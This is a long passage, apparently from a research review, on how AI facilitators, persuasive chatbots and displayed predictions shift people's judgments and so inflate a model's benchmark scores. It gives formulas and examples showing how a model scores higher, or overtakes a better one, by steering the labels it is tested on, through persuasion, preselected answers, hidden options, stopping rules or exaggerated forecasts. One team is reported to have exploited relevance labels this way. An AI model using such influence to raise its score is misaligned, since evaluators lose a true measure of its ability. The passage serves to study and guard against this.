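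Most groups' average opinion became more moderate with the deliberative facilitator. With the supportive one, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already favoured, including one that had started with three of its four members against the policy. Students also said the deliberative facilitator did more to bring in new arguments and make them reconsider.

The supportive facilitator may have strengthened the majority's view by summarising it, much as the charity facilitator may have strengthened an unusual proposal by repeating it. But four groups are far too few to establish this. The researchers did not formally test the changes in opinion and call their findings descriptive. They also had no groups without AI, so the groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway.

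If the difference is real, a researcher couldn't avoid influencing people just by telling a facilitator to be balanced. A facilitator told to add missing arguments may pull a one-sided group back towards the middle, while one told to look for common ground may help the group become more extreme. Either instruction could seem neutral to the person who wrote it.

### When researchers tell a model to persuade

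Persuasion experiments show how far a conversation with an AI can move people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points more towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

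The 0.94-point change in DeliberationBench would also be 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, but the two figures measure different things. The DeliberationBench figure counts movement in any direction and includes noise, while the persuasion figure counts only net movement towards the model's side, beyond any change in the comparison group. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts in their experiment as modest compared with those in the persuasion experiment.

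Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques from psychology, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by about 3.5 points in how far they moved people, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. An update could therefore change a facilitator's influence even if the researcher kept the same instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual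 claims the AI made under those conditions were inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift towards the assigned position, minus the shift among people who chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The AI figure comes from the two experiments that included the debaters.

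| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could supply and how quickly. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

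Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded people more. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. An AI facilitator meant to be neutral may also influence people considerably if it answers every question with a long list of facts, even without any instruction to persuade, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

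### How many answers would change?

An average shift doesn't show how many people end up with a different answer. Suppose the average shift is ten points on a 100-point scale where 50 divides opposition from support. If everyone moved ten points, only people who started within ten points of the middle could change sides. But if one person in five moved 50 points and the others didn't move, up to a fifth of the group could change sides.

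For a test that uses labels such as "support" or "oppose", the more useful measure is the *adoption rate*, the share of items on which people end up with the answer the facilitator leans toward because of its influence. None of these experiments measured it. The closest figure comes from the 2026 persuasion study. Of the people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Some of those who switched after talking to a model might have done so anyway, so the adoption rate among these opponents was probably below 48%. It would presumably be lower still for a facilitator that wasn't trying to persuade them.

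### How long do the shifts last?

Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift caused by GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

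These studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined into a single curve. But both suggest that an answer recorded just after a conversation reflects a good deal of influence that won't last. Deliberative polls record their final answers at this point too. If the reflective label is meant to be a view the person will hold for years, recording it so soon makes it less accurate as well as less independent.

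Although small, the effect that remained after ten months is notable because it came from a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A facilitator that a person consults every week could renew its influence before it faded, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations.

### What goes with a larger shift

How far people's views move depends on the topic, in ways that are hard to predict. In DeliberationBench, ratings changed more on questions about chatbots than on national politics, perhaps because people had less settled views about chatbots, though noisier answers could also explain the difference. In the charity experiment, facilitators tended to shift allocations for the charities where those allocations varied most. Members of the Habermas Machine assembly changed their views on asylum but not on Brexit.

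The effect also depends on people's starting views. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, those who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 across all participants. They had further to move, which may explain much of the difference. A facilitator may therefore have the greatest effect on people whose unassisted answers would have differed from the view it leans toward.

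The evidence that the facilitator's role matters is weaker. GPT-4o helped groups share facts without detectably changing their choices, while AI discussion partners and persuaders shifted people's opinions. A facilitator that supplies arguments plausibly has more influence than one that manages the conversation, but these studies also differed in topics, models and measures. The charity study also suggests that even a summariser can affect the result.

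The best evidence concerns instructions, because the 2025 study assigned them at random. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction did, but every model had already been told to persuade. To learn how much influence remains when a model isn't told to persuade, researchers would have to compare neutral and persuasive instructions using the same model and questions. None of these experiments did so.

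## When does that movement raise the model's score?

A facilitator that changes people's answers raises a model's score only if the new answers match the model's predictions more often than the old ones did. The score falls if they match less often, and gains and losses can cancel out, leaving it the same even though the labels have changed. A short formula gives the size of the effect. The measurements all come from annotation, labelling texts or data by hand, where people often correct a model's suggestions instead of starting from nothing.

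### A formula for score inflation

Suppose a model is tested on predicting 100 considered judgments. If people made those judgments without an AI facilitator, the model would predict 60 of them correctly, so its accuracy on unassisted labels, A, is 0.60. The facilitator settles the answer to 15 of the questions, so the adoption rate, s, is 0.15. The share of the model's predictions that match the facilitator's lean is q. Assume for now that the 15 questions are typical of the whole test.

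On the other 85 questions the facilitator makes no difference, and the model gets 60% of them right, or 51. On the 15 that the facilitator settles, the label is the lean, so the model is right whenever it predicted the lean. If it always did so, it gets all 15 and scores 66 out of 100. In general:

accuracy on assisted labels = (1 − s)A + sq

Subtracting A gives the score inflation:

score inflation = s(q − A)

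| How often the model predicts the lean (q) | Accuracy on assisted labels | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | −0.03 |

The facilitator has the same influence on people in all four rows. In the third row, that influence determines 15 answers but the score doesn't change, so a stable score isn't evidence that the labels are independent. In the fourth row, a model loses points for disagreeing with the facilitator.

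A model that runs the discussion has a q of 1 only if it predicts its own lean for everyone. It may lean towards resuming construction of the two reactors and still predict that a woman who has voted Green all her life will want to halt it. The formula therefore gives the largest bonus to a model whose predictions don't depend on the person.

The value of s includes every question the facilitator settles, including those people would have answered the same way alone. In the first row, the model would have been right about nine of the 15 anyway, so only six labels change. If the facilitator had instead changed 15 labels to its lean, a model that always predicts the lean would gain all 15 and score 0.75.

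### How a worse model can win

Suppose researchers use these labels to compare two models. The first ran the discussions, always predicts its own lean and has an unassisted accuracy of 0.60. The second has an unassisted accuracy of 0.64, but its predictions match the facilitator's lean only 60% of the time. With an adoption rate of 15%, the second model scores 0.85 × 0.64 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.634. The facilitator scores 0.66, which puts it 2.6 points ahead even though its unassisted accuracy is four points lower. With these figures, the ranking reverses at any adoption rate above about 9%.

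This movement can also distort the comparison with a rule that predicts no change. Suppose people's first answers match their unassisted labels on 58% of questions and match the facilitator's lean on 50%. On the assisted labels, the rule's score falls from 0.58 to about 0.57, while the score of the facilitator's model rises to 0.66. The model's lead over the rule grows from two points to nine, although the model is no better at predicting people.

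### When the adopted questions are not typical

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to adopt the lean whether or not the model's prediction was already right. A more general version holds for any pattern of adoption, as long as the facilitator leaves the other answers alone. It multiplies s by the difference between how often the model predicted the lean on the questions the facilitator settles and how often it would have been right about them without the facilitator.

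The size of the rise can depend a good deal on which questions are affected. If a model always predicts the lean and would have got all 15 questions wrong, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. If it would have got them all right, its score doesn't change. In a less extreme case, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The easy ones have an unassisted accuracy of 0.80 and an adoption rate of 5%, and the hard ones have an accuracy of 0.40 and an adoption rate of 25%. The averages are still 0.60 and 15%, but the score rises to 0.68, compared with 0.66 if both halves had the same adoption rate.

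People seem to accept suggestions more readily on hard questions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures, planted errors in some and told the workers that an AI had produced them. Workers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Some workers might have made the same mistakes without a suggestion, so the missed errors may not all be due to the suggestions.

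Workers with a more favourable view of AI also accepted more wrong suggestions, so the same facilitator could inflate a score more with one panel of participants than with another. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and workers made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure.

Models told to persuade have the most effect on people who start out disagreeing. If the same is true of neutral facilitators, the simple formula will underestimate the inflation in the score of a model that usually predicts the lean, because that model would have got most of the adopted questions wrong without the facilitator.

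### A measured reversal

The clearest case of a reversed ranking predates today's language models. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. A parser identifies which other word each word depends on, and in what role. In "she sold the car", "car" depends on "sold" as its object. The score is the share of words for which the parser gets both right.

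The researchers made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences written by learners of English. For the first, one trained student annotated each sentence from scratch and another checked the result. For the other two, students corrected the output of a parser, Turbo for one key and RBG for the other, without being told where it came from.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
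| Human annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers score almost the same on the human key, and each wins on the key that students made from its output. The students had months of experience with this kind of work but still stayed close to the answer they were shown, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

These figures can also be used to check the formula. Turbo's predictions are identical to the suggestions in its own key, so q is 1, and its rise from 82.3% to 89.2% implies an adoption rate of 39%. The same calculation for RBG gives 32%. The two parsers agreed on 87.3% of words, so the formula predicts that RBG should gain 2.1 points on Turbo's key and that Turbo should gain 1.6 on RBG's. The actual gains were 2.8 and 2.1, so the formula predicts the right direction but only about three quarters of the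 size, perhaps because students were more likely to leave an error uncorrected when both parsers had made it.

The higher scores might have been deserved if the parsers had helped the students find better answers. To check this, other students compared the keys wherever they disagreed, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human version to corrected Turbo output in 62–64% of cases and to corrected RBG output in 57–61%. They preferred the human version 74–85% of the time when only one parser had proposed the disputed answer, but only 52–58% of the time when both had.

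### Sorting quotes into themes

Language models have produced larger effects on tasks with less clear-cut answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from community discussions. The main experiment used 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and a list of 20 themes, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five workers labelled each quote, and a theme went into the answer key if at least three of them chose it.

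Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, in one of three forms: a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or options already highlighted. Another group saw a plain list from Meta's Llama 3.1. Both models are now several generations old.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's tags that are also in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's tags that the model found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the key attaches a theme to 20 quotes and the model attaches it to 25, with ten quotes in common. Precision is then 0.40, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most themes are absent from most quotes, so a model that tagged nothing would usually be right.

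GPT-4's mean F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 on the unassisted key and 0.79 on the key from workers who saw its list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the key from workers who saw Llama's list. Schroeder and colleagues calculated these scores only for the plain lists, but the other two forms of suggestion influenced the workers similarly. The workers' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on the form. If people would have accepted 40 of every 100 tags anyway, the suggestions must have led them to accept 41 to 47 of the other 60, which is an adoption rate of 68–78%, far above the 15% in the worked example.

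Inattention doesn't seem to explain this. Workers with suggestions were no faster than those without and failed about as many basic comprehension questions. They also reported more confidence in their answers. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

A majority vote averages out mistakes that differ between people, but it can magnify an influence they all share. Suppose each of five people independently has a 45% chance of accepting a tag. A majority will accept it 41% of the time. If the same suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will accept it 84% of the time.

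The effect varied widely between themes. GPT-4's F1 for organisations that earned people's trust rose from 0.28 to 0.82, and for mistrust of the vaccine from 0.65 to 0.94. For unmet community needs it rose only from 0.45 to 0.55, and for the post-pandemic future it stayed at 0.81. Many themes appeared in only a few quotes, so chance accounts for some of this variation. The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the labels. "Basing decisions on data" appeared in four quotes in the unassisted key and 19 in the key from workers who saw GPT-4's list.

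Part of the rise may reflect better labels. Workers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately on many themes, so those who saw no suggestions may have missed some themes that were present. The models clearly scored higher on the assisted labels, but the study, unlike the parser experiment, had no blind judge to compare the two sets of labels, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better labels.

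Specialists are also susceptible to a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each of four transcripts went to one expert who saw GPT-4's choices and one who didn't. GPT-4 had an average precision of 44.0% and recall of 57.7% against the labels of experts who hadn't seen its choices. Against the labels of those who had, its precision was 71.4% and its recall 79.5%. Combining these averages gives an F1 of about 0.50 without suggestions and 0.75 with them.

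The gain in agreement also varied a great deal between experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, one expert's agreement with GPT-4 was 0.29 without suggestions and 0.84 with them, while another's was 0.60 and 0.62. Each expert worked on different transcripts in the two conditions, so differences between the transcripts may explain some of this variation. With four experts and four transcripts, the average gain is much less certain than in the study of online workers.

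### When people see reasons instead of an answer

In all these experiments, people saw the model's answer, whereas a facilitator in a reflection study might give only reasons. One small annotation exercise came closer to giving only reasons. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) asked five people to rate 100 chatbot replies from 1 to 5. The raters then saw the faults that GPT-4 had found in each reply, such as a contradiction or needless repetition, but not GPT-4's own rating, and could revise their ratings.

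After the raters revised their ratings, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings rose from 0.73 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. They changed ratings only for replies in which GPT-4 had found a fault, and most revisions lowered the rating. A list of faults strongly suggests a low rating, so the raters could often have guessed GPT-4's rating. They may also have noticed real problems they had missed. No comparison group took a second look without the list, so it is unclear how much of the change came from GPT-4.

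The raters' agreement with one another also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86. People who see the same suggestions will tend to agree even when the suggestions are wrong, though researchers usually take higher agreement as a sign of more reliable labels. In the study of community discussions, only 8% of GPT-4's tags were chosen by all five workers without suggestions, compared with 38% when the tags were already highlighted.

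A model can also influence labels by changing which answers are available. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the experts had to agree on a list of topics before assigning them. The two who saw a list written by GPT-4 ended up with 12 topics between them, mostly from that list, while the two who worked without it ended up with 27. All four then merged their lists into a final 20. Five of these were missing from GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended. Even the "unassisted" labels in the later experiment therefore came from a list that GPT-4 had influenced.

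### Why rankings sometimes survive

AI assistance sometimes changes labels only slightly, and even when labels change, the models' ranking may stay the same. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) examined a search-system competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute's assessors judged how well passages of text answered a question. The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the passages and removed those it rated as irrelevant.

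The assessors rejected 28% of the remaining passages as irrelevant on questions where they couldn't see GPT-4o's grades, and 24% on questions where they could. The share they rated highly was also about the same. The two conditions covered different questions, and similar totals could hide changes to individual passages, but there is no sign here of influence as large as that found among online workers.

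The researchers then ranked 77 entries from 19 teams. GPT-4o's grades alone produced a ranking close to that of the fully manual process, and showing its grades to the assessors did not bring the ranking any closer. The rankings can be close even if a model's lean affects the labels, because raising every entry's score by the same amount does not change their order. The order changes when one entry matches the lean much more often than the others do.

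A team can cause this deliberately. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, a reply to this study, notes that one team (2024) used a language model's relevance judgments as the last step in ranking its results, to show how an entry could exploit such labels.

Labels can also penalise a newer model that no longer shares an older one's lean. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where translators correct the output of a translation system that the company later replaces. The corrected translations keep much of the old system's wording, so a new system that translates a phrase in a better, more conversational way can score lower on measures that compare its output with them. In the formula's terms, its q has fallen below its A.

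Correcting a model's output is still an accepted way to make an answer key. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists it as one option and advises using a strong model, ideally not the one under test. For the dataset in *ROBoto2* (2025), experts judged possible bias in clinical trials and could see and change a model's answers. The researchers could count the changes, but they acknowledge that the count can't show whether seeing the answers influenced the experts. They left measuring any such influence to future work.

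### From suggested answers to real reflection

The adoption rates from annotation are a poor guide to how often people would adopt a facilitator's view. The annotators usually saw the exact answer that researchers later scored, so q was 1. A facilitator might only ask questions, and its predictions about a particular person may differ from its lean. Online workers sorting strangers' remarks have little reason to resist a plausible suggestion, but a woman who has opposed nuclear power for years has a view to defend. However, a facilitator can talk to her for an hour, answer her objections and give her reasons she hadn't considered, while most annotators saw only a tag. Adoption could be lower or higher than in annotation, and the experiments on opinion change don't show which.

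No published study appears to have measured score inflation on labels from real reflection. Measuring it would require a model's predictions and both assisted and unassisted labels for the same questions. Hewitt and colleagues have both kinds of label but did not score predictions. Jang and colleagues studied a panel that had no help from AI, and the Waterloo researchers had no unassisted labels.

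## Can a model's prediction bring about the judgment it predicts?

A prediction can change a person's judgment even if nobody argues for the predicted view. A woman who reads a model's prediction that she will favour finishing the two reactors learns nothing about nuclear power, but she may still shift her answer towards the prediction. A prediction that changes the judgment it is about is *self-fulfilling* if the change makes it more accurate and *self-defeating* if the change makes it less accurate.

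A prediction can change a label only if it reaches the person whose judgment it predicts or affects what happens to her during reflection. Researchers may show it to her, or a form may fill it in as her answer. A system may also use it to choose her options or to decide when to stop asking questions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on this subject, goes too far in holding that predictions have such effects whenever they concern people, because a prediction kept in a locked file influences nobody.

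### Showing people the prediction

The best evidence on displayed predictions comes from recommender systems, programs that predict how much a user will like a film or a product. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), people re-rated films they had rated before. When they saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below the original, their new ratings moved towards it, whether or not the prediction was accurate. The study also found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions.

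Those people were recalling films they had already seen. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) examines opinions that people were forming for the first time, which is closer to a reflective label. In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers showed most of them a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw the high number before the episode gave it 3.48 on average, those who saw the low number gave it 2.78, and a group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

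The gap of 0.70 points shrank to 0.25 when the researchers described the system as an early version still in testing, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. So people seem to give less weight to a forecast from a source they have reason to doubt. A language model with a reputation for understanding people might have more influence than these recommender systems did, but the researchers did not test one.

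Other viewers saw the number after the episode, just before they rated it. The gap was 0.55 points, which was not significantly different from the gap among viewers who saw it before the episode. The number therefore probably affected how people turned their impressions into a rating more than how they watched the show. If the same is true of political opinions, hiding a forecast during the discussion will do little good if the final questionnaire then shows it.

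Two further experiments used ratings of jokes and predictions from a working recommender system, which the researchers adjusted up or down. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the effect is linear, so doubling the change to the displayed prediction roughly doubles the change in people's ratings. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that showing a prediction as a graphic rather than a number reduced its influence, but no design removed it.

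### How display shrinks an error

Suppose that 50% of a group would favour resuming construction if they reflected without seeing a forecast, but they are shown a model's forecast of 70%. If the forecast's effect on support is linear, with each point of error moving support 0.4 points towards the forecast, the 20-point error raises support by eight points, to 58%. The researchers then compare the forecast with this result and record an error of 12 points instead of 20.

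Let b be the number of points that support moves for each point of error. In general:

support after display = unassisted support + b × (forecast − unassisted support)

measured error = (1 − b) × true error

| Movement per point of error (b) | Support after a 70% forecast | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 42% | 28 points |
| 0 | 50% | 20 points |
| 0.4 | 58% | 12 points |
| 1 | 70% | 0 points |

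In the last row, people adopt whatever the model forecasts, so any forecast would appear perfect. In the first row, people move away from the forecast and the model appears worse than it is.

The sitcom experiment gives a rough idea of b. The two displayed ratings were three points apart and the average ratings were 0.70 points apart, so b was about 0.23. At that value, the researchers would measure the 20-point error as about 15 points. On questions where people have settled views, b could be much smaller.

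Showing a group one model's forecast can also make that model score better than a more accurate one. Suppose 50% of the group would support a proposal if they saw no forecast. The first model forecasts 70% and a second forecasts 40%, so their errors are 20 and 10 points. If the group sees only the first model's forecast and support rises to 58%, the first model's measured error falls to 12 points and the second's rises to 18.

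A researcher who knew b could divide the measured error by 1 − b to recover the true error. In practice, b varies. If it is 0.2 on one question and 0.6 on another, and the measured error on both is 12 points, the true errors are 15 and 30 points. A correction based on the average b of 0.4 would put both at 20. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tried to correct ratings in this way after people had given them and found the approach "very problematic", probably because the effect differs so much between users and items. It recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings.

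### Filling in the expected answer

A person who only sees a forecast still has to write her own answer. If the form preselects the predicted answer, she has to act only if she disagrees.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested an interface of this kind. They asked 450 people to choose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 to choose between films. A language model had first listed ten qualities that might matter to people, such as a film's emotional depth. Each person made 20 choices. Some also saw three statements of what each choice suggested about their preferences, and could affirm or remove each statement. Others saw a scale for each of three qualities, with a level already selected that they could change. In the film version, the scale ran from "skip" to "love".

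The researchers then compared two models of each person's preferences. One used only the person's choices, and the other also used their responses to the statements or scales. When people affirmed or removed statements about films, the second model's accuracy in predicting their choices was 0.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet people preferred the second model's summary of their tastes and rated its predictions as more accurate.

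A test that used people's choices as the answer key would therefore have found no clear difference between the models, while one that used their ratings of the predictions would have favoured the second model. People may have recognised statements in the summary they had already approved, or the summary may have captured something about their tastes that 20 choices were too few to reveal. The comparison is also imperfect, because people rated summaries and predictions made with settings fixed in advance, while the accuracy figures use settings the researchers tuned afterwards. In the other three comparisons, people's responses did improve accuracy, by between 2.3 and 4.5 points.

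The experiment can't show how often people kept a level only because the program had selected it. To find out, the researchers would have had to select the predicted level for some people and a random level for others. Any increase in how often people chose a level when the program had selected it would measure the effect of pre-selection.

Asking people to rate a prediction also changes the question. It is easier to say yes to "Is it right that you would favour resuming construction?" than to answer "What would you favour?" Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 40 firmly favour resuming, 40 firmly favour halting, and 20 are so undecided that they would accept either prediction. If the researchers ask everyone to choose a side, a model that guesses at random will match about half of the answers. If they instead ask whether the model's prediction is right, about 40 of the 80 people with firm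 views and all 20 of the undecided will say yes. The model's score rises from about 50 to about 60, although nobody's views have changed.

### Hiding the options that people would have chosen

A prediction can also affect a label by determining which options people see, even if they never see the prediction. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine uses members' predicted rankings of statements to simulate an election, then shows members only the winner or the top few. If a predicted ranking is wrong, the group may never see the statement it would have liked best.

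Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are discussing the two reactors, and the machine has drafted three statements. The first proposes finishing both reactors, the second finishing just one, and the third waiting a year. The model predicts Ana's and Ben's rankings correctly but puts Chloe's top two in the wrong order.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Finish both | Finish one | Wait |
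| Ben | Finish one | Finish both | Wait |
| Chloe, true ranking | Finish one | Finish both | Wait |
| Chloe, predicted ranking | Finish both | Finish one | Wait |

If the members voted on all three statements, "finish one" would beat "finish both" by two votes to one and "wait" by three to none. In the simulated election, "finish both" beats "finish one" by two to one, so the machine shows the group only "finish both". All three members prefer that to waiting, so they may well approve it. The record then shows that the group endorsed the statement the model expected to win.

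Each member's ranking contains three paired comparisons, and the model predicted eight of the nine correctly. But the one it got wrong decided the election, and the members' responses can't reveal the mistake because nobody saw "finish one". A researcher who used the approved statement as the label would count the prediction as correct.

If the machine had shown two statements, the group could have picked "finish one" and exposed the mistake. With four statements, as in the machine's citizens' assembly, a small error like this one would be less likely to exclude the group's favourite, but a larger one still could. Researchers could check how often the favourite is excluded by adding a few randomly chosen rejected statements to the set that members rank.

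Recommender research has long had a version of this problem. Many test sets consist of ratings that users gave while a recommender system was running. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) discusses this for MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose users' ratings researchers often use. Critics noted as early as 1994 that most of the ratings in such a set may be for films a recommender had picked. If the recommender wrongly passed over a film a user would have loved, the set may contain no rating to show the mistake.

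### Stopping when the model is confident

A system can also use its predictions to decide how long a person reflects. The full algorithm in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps asking a person about new scenes until the model's uncertainty falls below a set threshold, although the study stopped after one. Participants gave their test labels later and alone, so this stopping rule could not simply select an answer that matched the prediction, as it could if a study used the last answer in the conversation as the label.

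Suppose a model initially gives an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, that a woman will favour resuming construction. Each remark she makes for one side multiplies that side's odds by four. The conversation ends when either side's odds reach 16 to one, or about 94%, and her last remark becomes the label.

The conversation ends with "resume" as soon as her remarks in favour of resuming outnumber the others by one, but it ends with "halt" only when her remarks in favour of halting lead by three. If she is evenly torn, so that each remark is equally likely to support either side, the conversation ends with "resume" three times out of four. If the researchers had fixed the number of remarks in advance, "resume" would have been the result half the time.

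The rule requires the same level of confidence for both answers, and the model gives her no arguments. The tilt comes entirely from the model's initial estimate, and it would disappear if that estimate were 50%. The model's prediction that she will favour resuming makes that label more likely, and the test then counts the label in the model's favour.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces economists' discussion of the effects of public forecasts to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern. Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people may respond to a published forecast in ways that make it wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread. If the forecast leads to drastic public health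 measures that work, it will look mistaken afterwards.

A prediction about someone's considered judgment could fail in the same way. A woman who dislikes being told what she will think may give the opposite answer. A human facilitator who sees a forecast that the group will ignore the cost of electricity may raise the subject. In both cases the model would score lower, even if it had correctly predicted what people would have concluded without the forecast.

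In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether a forecaster could allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, puts the question as whether there is a public prediction that would prove correct if people believed it. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a prediction can exist, using a theorem about fixed points, which are values that a process leaves unchanged.

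Suppose a group resists forecasts, so that support for resuming construction ends up at 80% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 70% produces 45% support, and a forecast of 40% produces 60%, so both are wrong. But a forecast of 53.3% produces 53.3% support. A forecast of 0% would be too low and a forecast of 100% too high, so as long as support responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast in between must be correct.

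If support jumps at some forecast value, there may be no forecast that matches the support it produces. For example, if 60% of people support resuming when the forecast is below 50%, but only 40% do when it is 50% or more, no forecast is correct. Jordan reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in a model of markets under uncertainty, where a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

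Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. In this example, the forecaster could switch randomly between 49.9% and 50%. The forecasts and the outcomes would then both average about 50%, although each forecast would be about ten points off.

A forecast that allows for its own effects may still be a poor guide to what people would have thought without it. Suppose 65% of the resistant group would have favoured resuming without seeing a forecast. The forecast of 53.3% would get a perfect score on the labels the group gave after seeing it, but would be nearly 12 points too low for the group's unassisted judgment.

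### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, applies the term to both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky and the bank therefore charges her a higher interest rate, she becomes more likely to default.

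Standard machine learning assumes that the distribution of cases and outcomes stays the same whichever model the researcher uses. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model. They write it as D(θ), where θ is the model's settings, such as the weight it gives to a person's age. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the distribution that its own predictions produce.

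A model can therefore be best in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model's predictions have produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model's risk measured on the data that its own predictions would produce.

Their example of a biased coin shows the difference and also applies to opinions. Suppose each person in a group has a 60% chance of favouring resumption if the model forecasts 50%, and each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% increases that chance by 0.3 points. If the model forecasts 60%, the chance becomes 63%, so the forecast is slightly too low.

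Perdomo and colleagues write the coin's original bias as μ and the strength of the forecast's effect as ε. Here, μ is 0.10 and ε is 0.3. The stable forecast is 1/2 + μ/(1 − ε), or about 64.3%, which matches the chance it produces. The optimal forecast is 1/2 + μ/(1 − 2ε), or 75%, which is 7.5 points higher than the 67.5% chance it produces.

The exaggerated forecast is optimal because error is measured as the average squared difference between the forecast and each person's answer, counting "resume" as 1 and "halt" as 0. The error is 0.225 for the forecast of 75% and 0.230 for the stable one. The higher forecast leads more people to agree with one another, which makes their answers easier to predict, and this lowers the error slightly more than the exaggeration raises it. If researchers scored each model on people's answers after they had seen its forecast, a model could outscore others by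 exaggerating.

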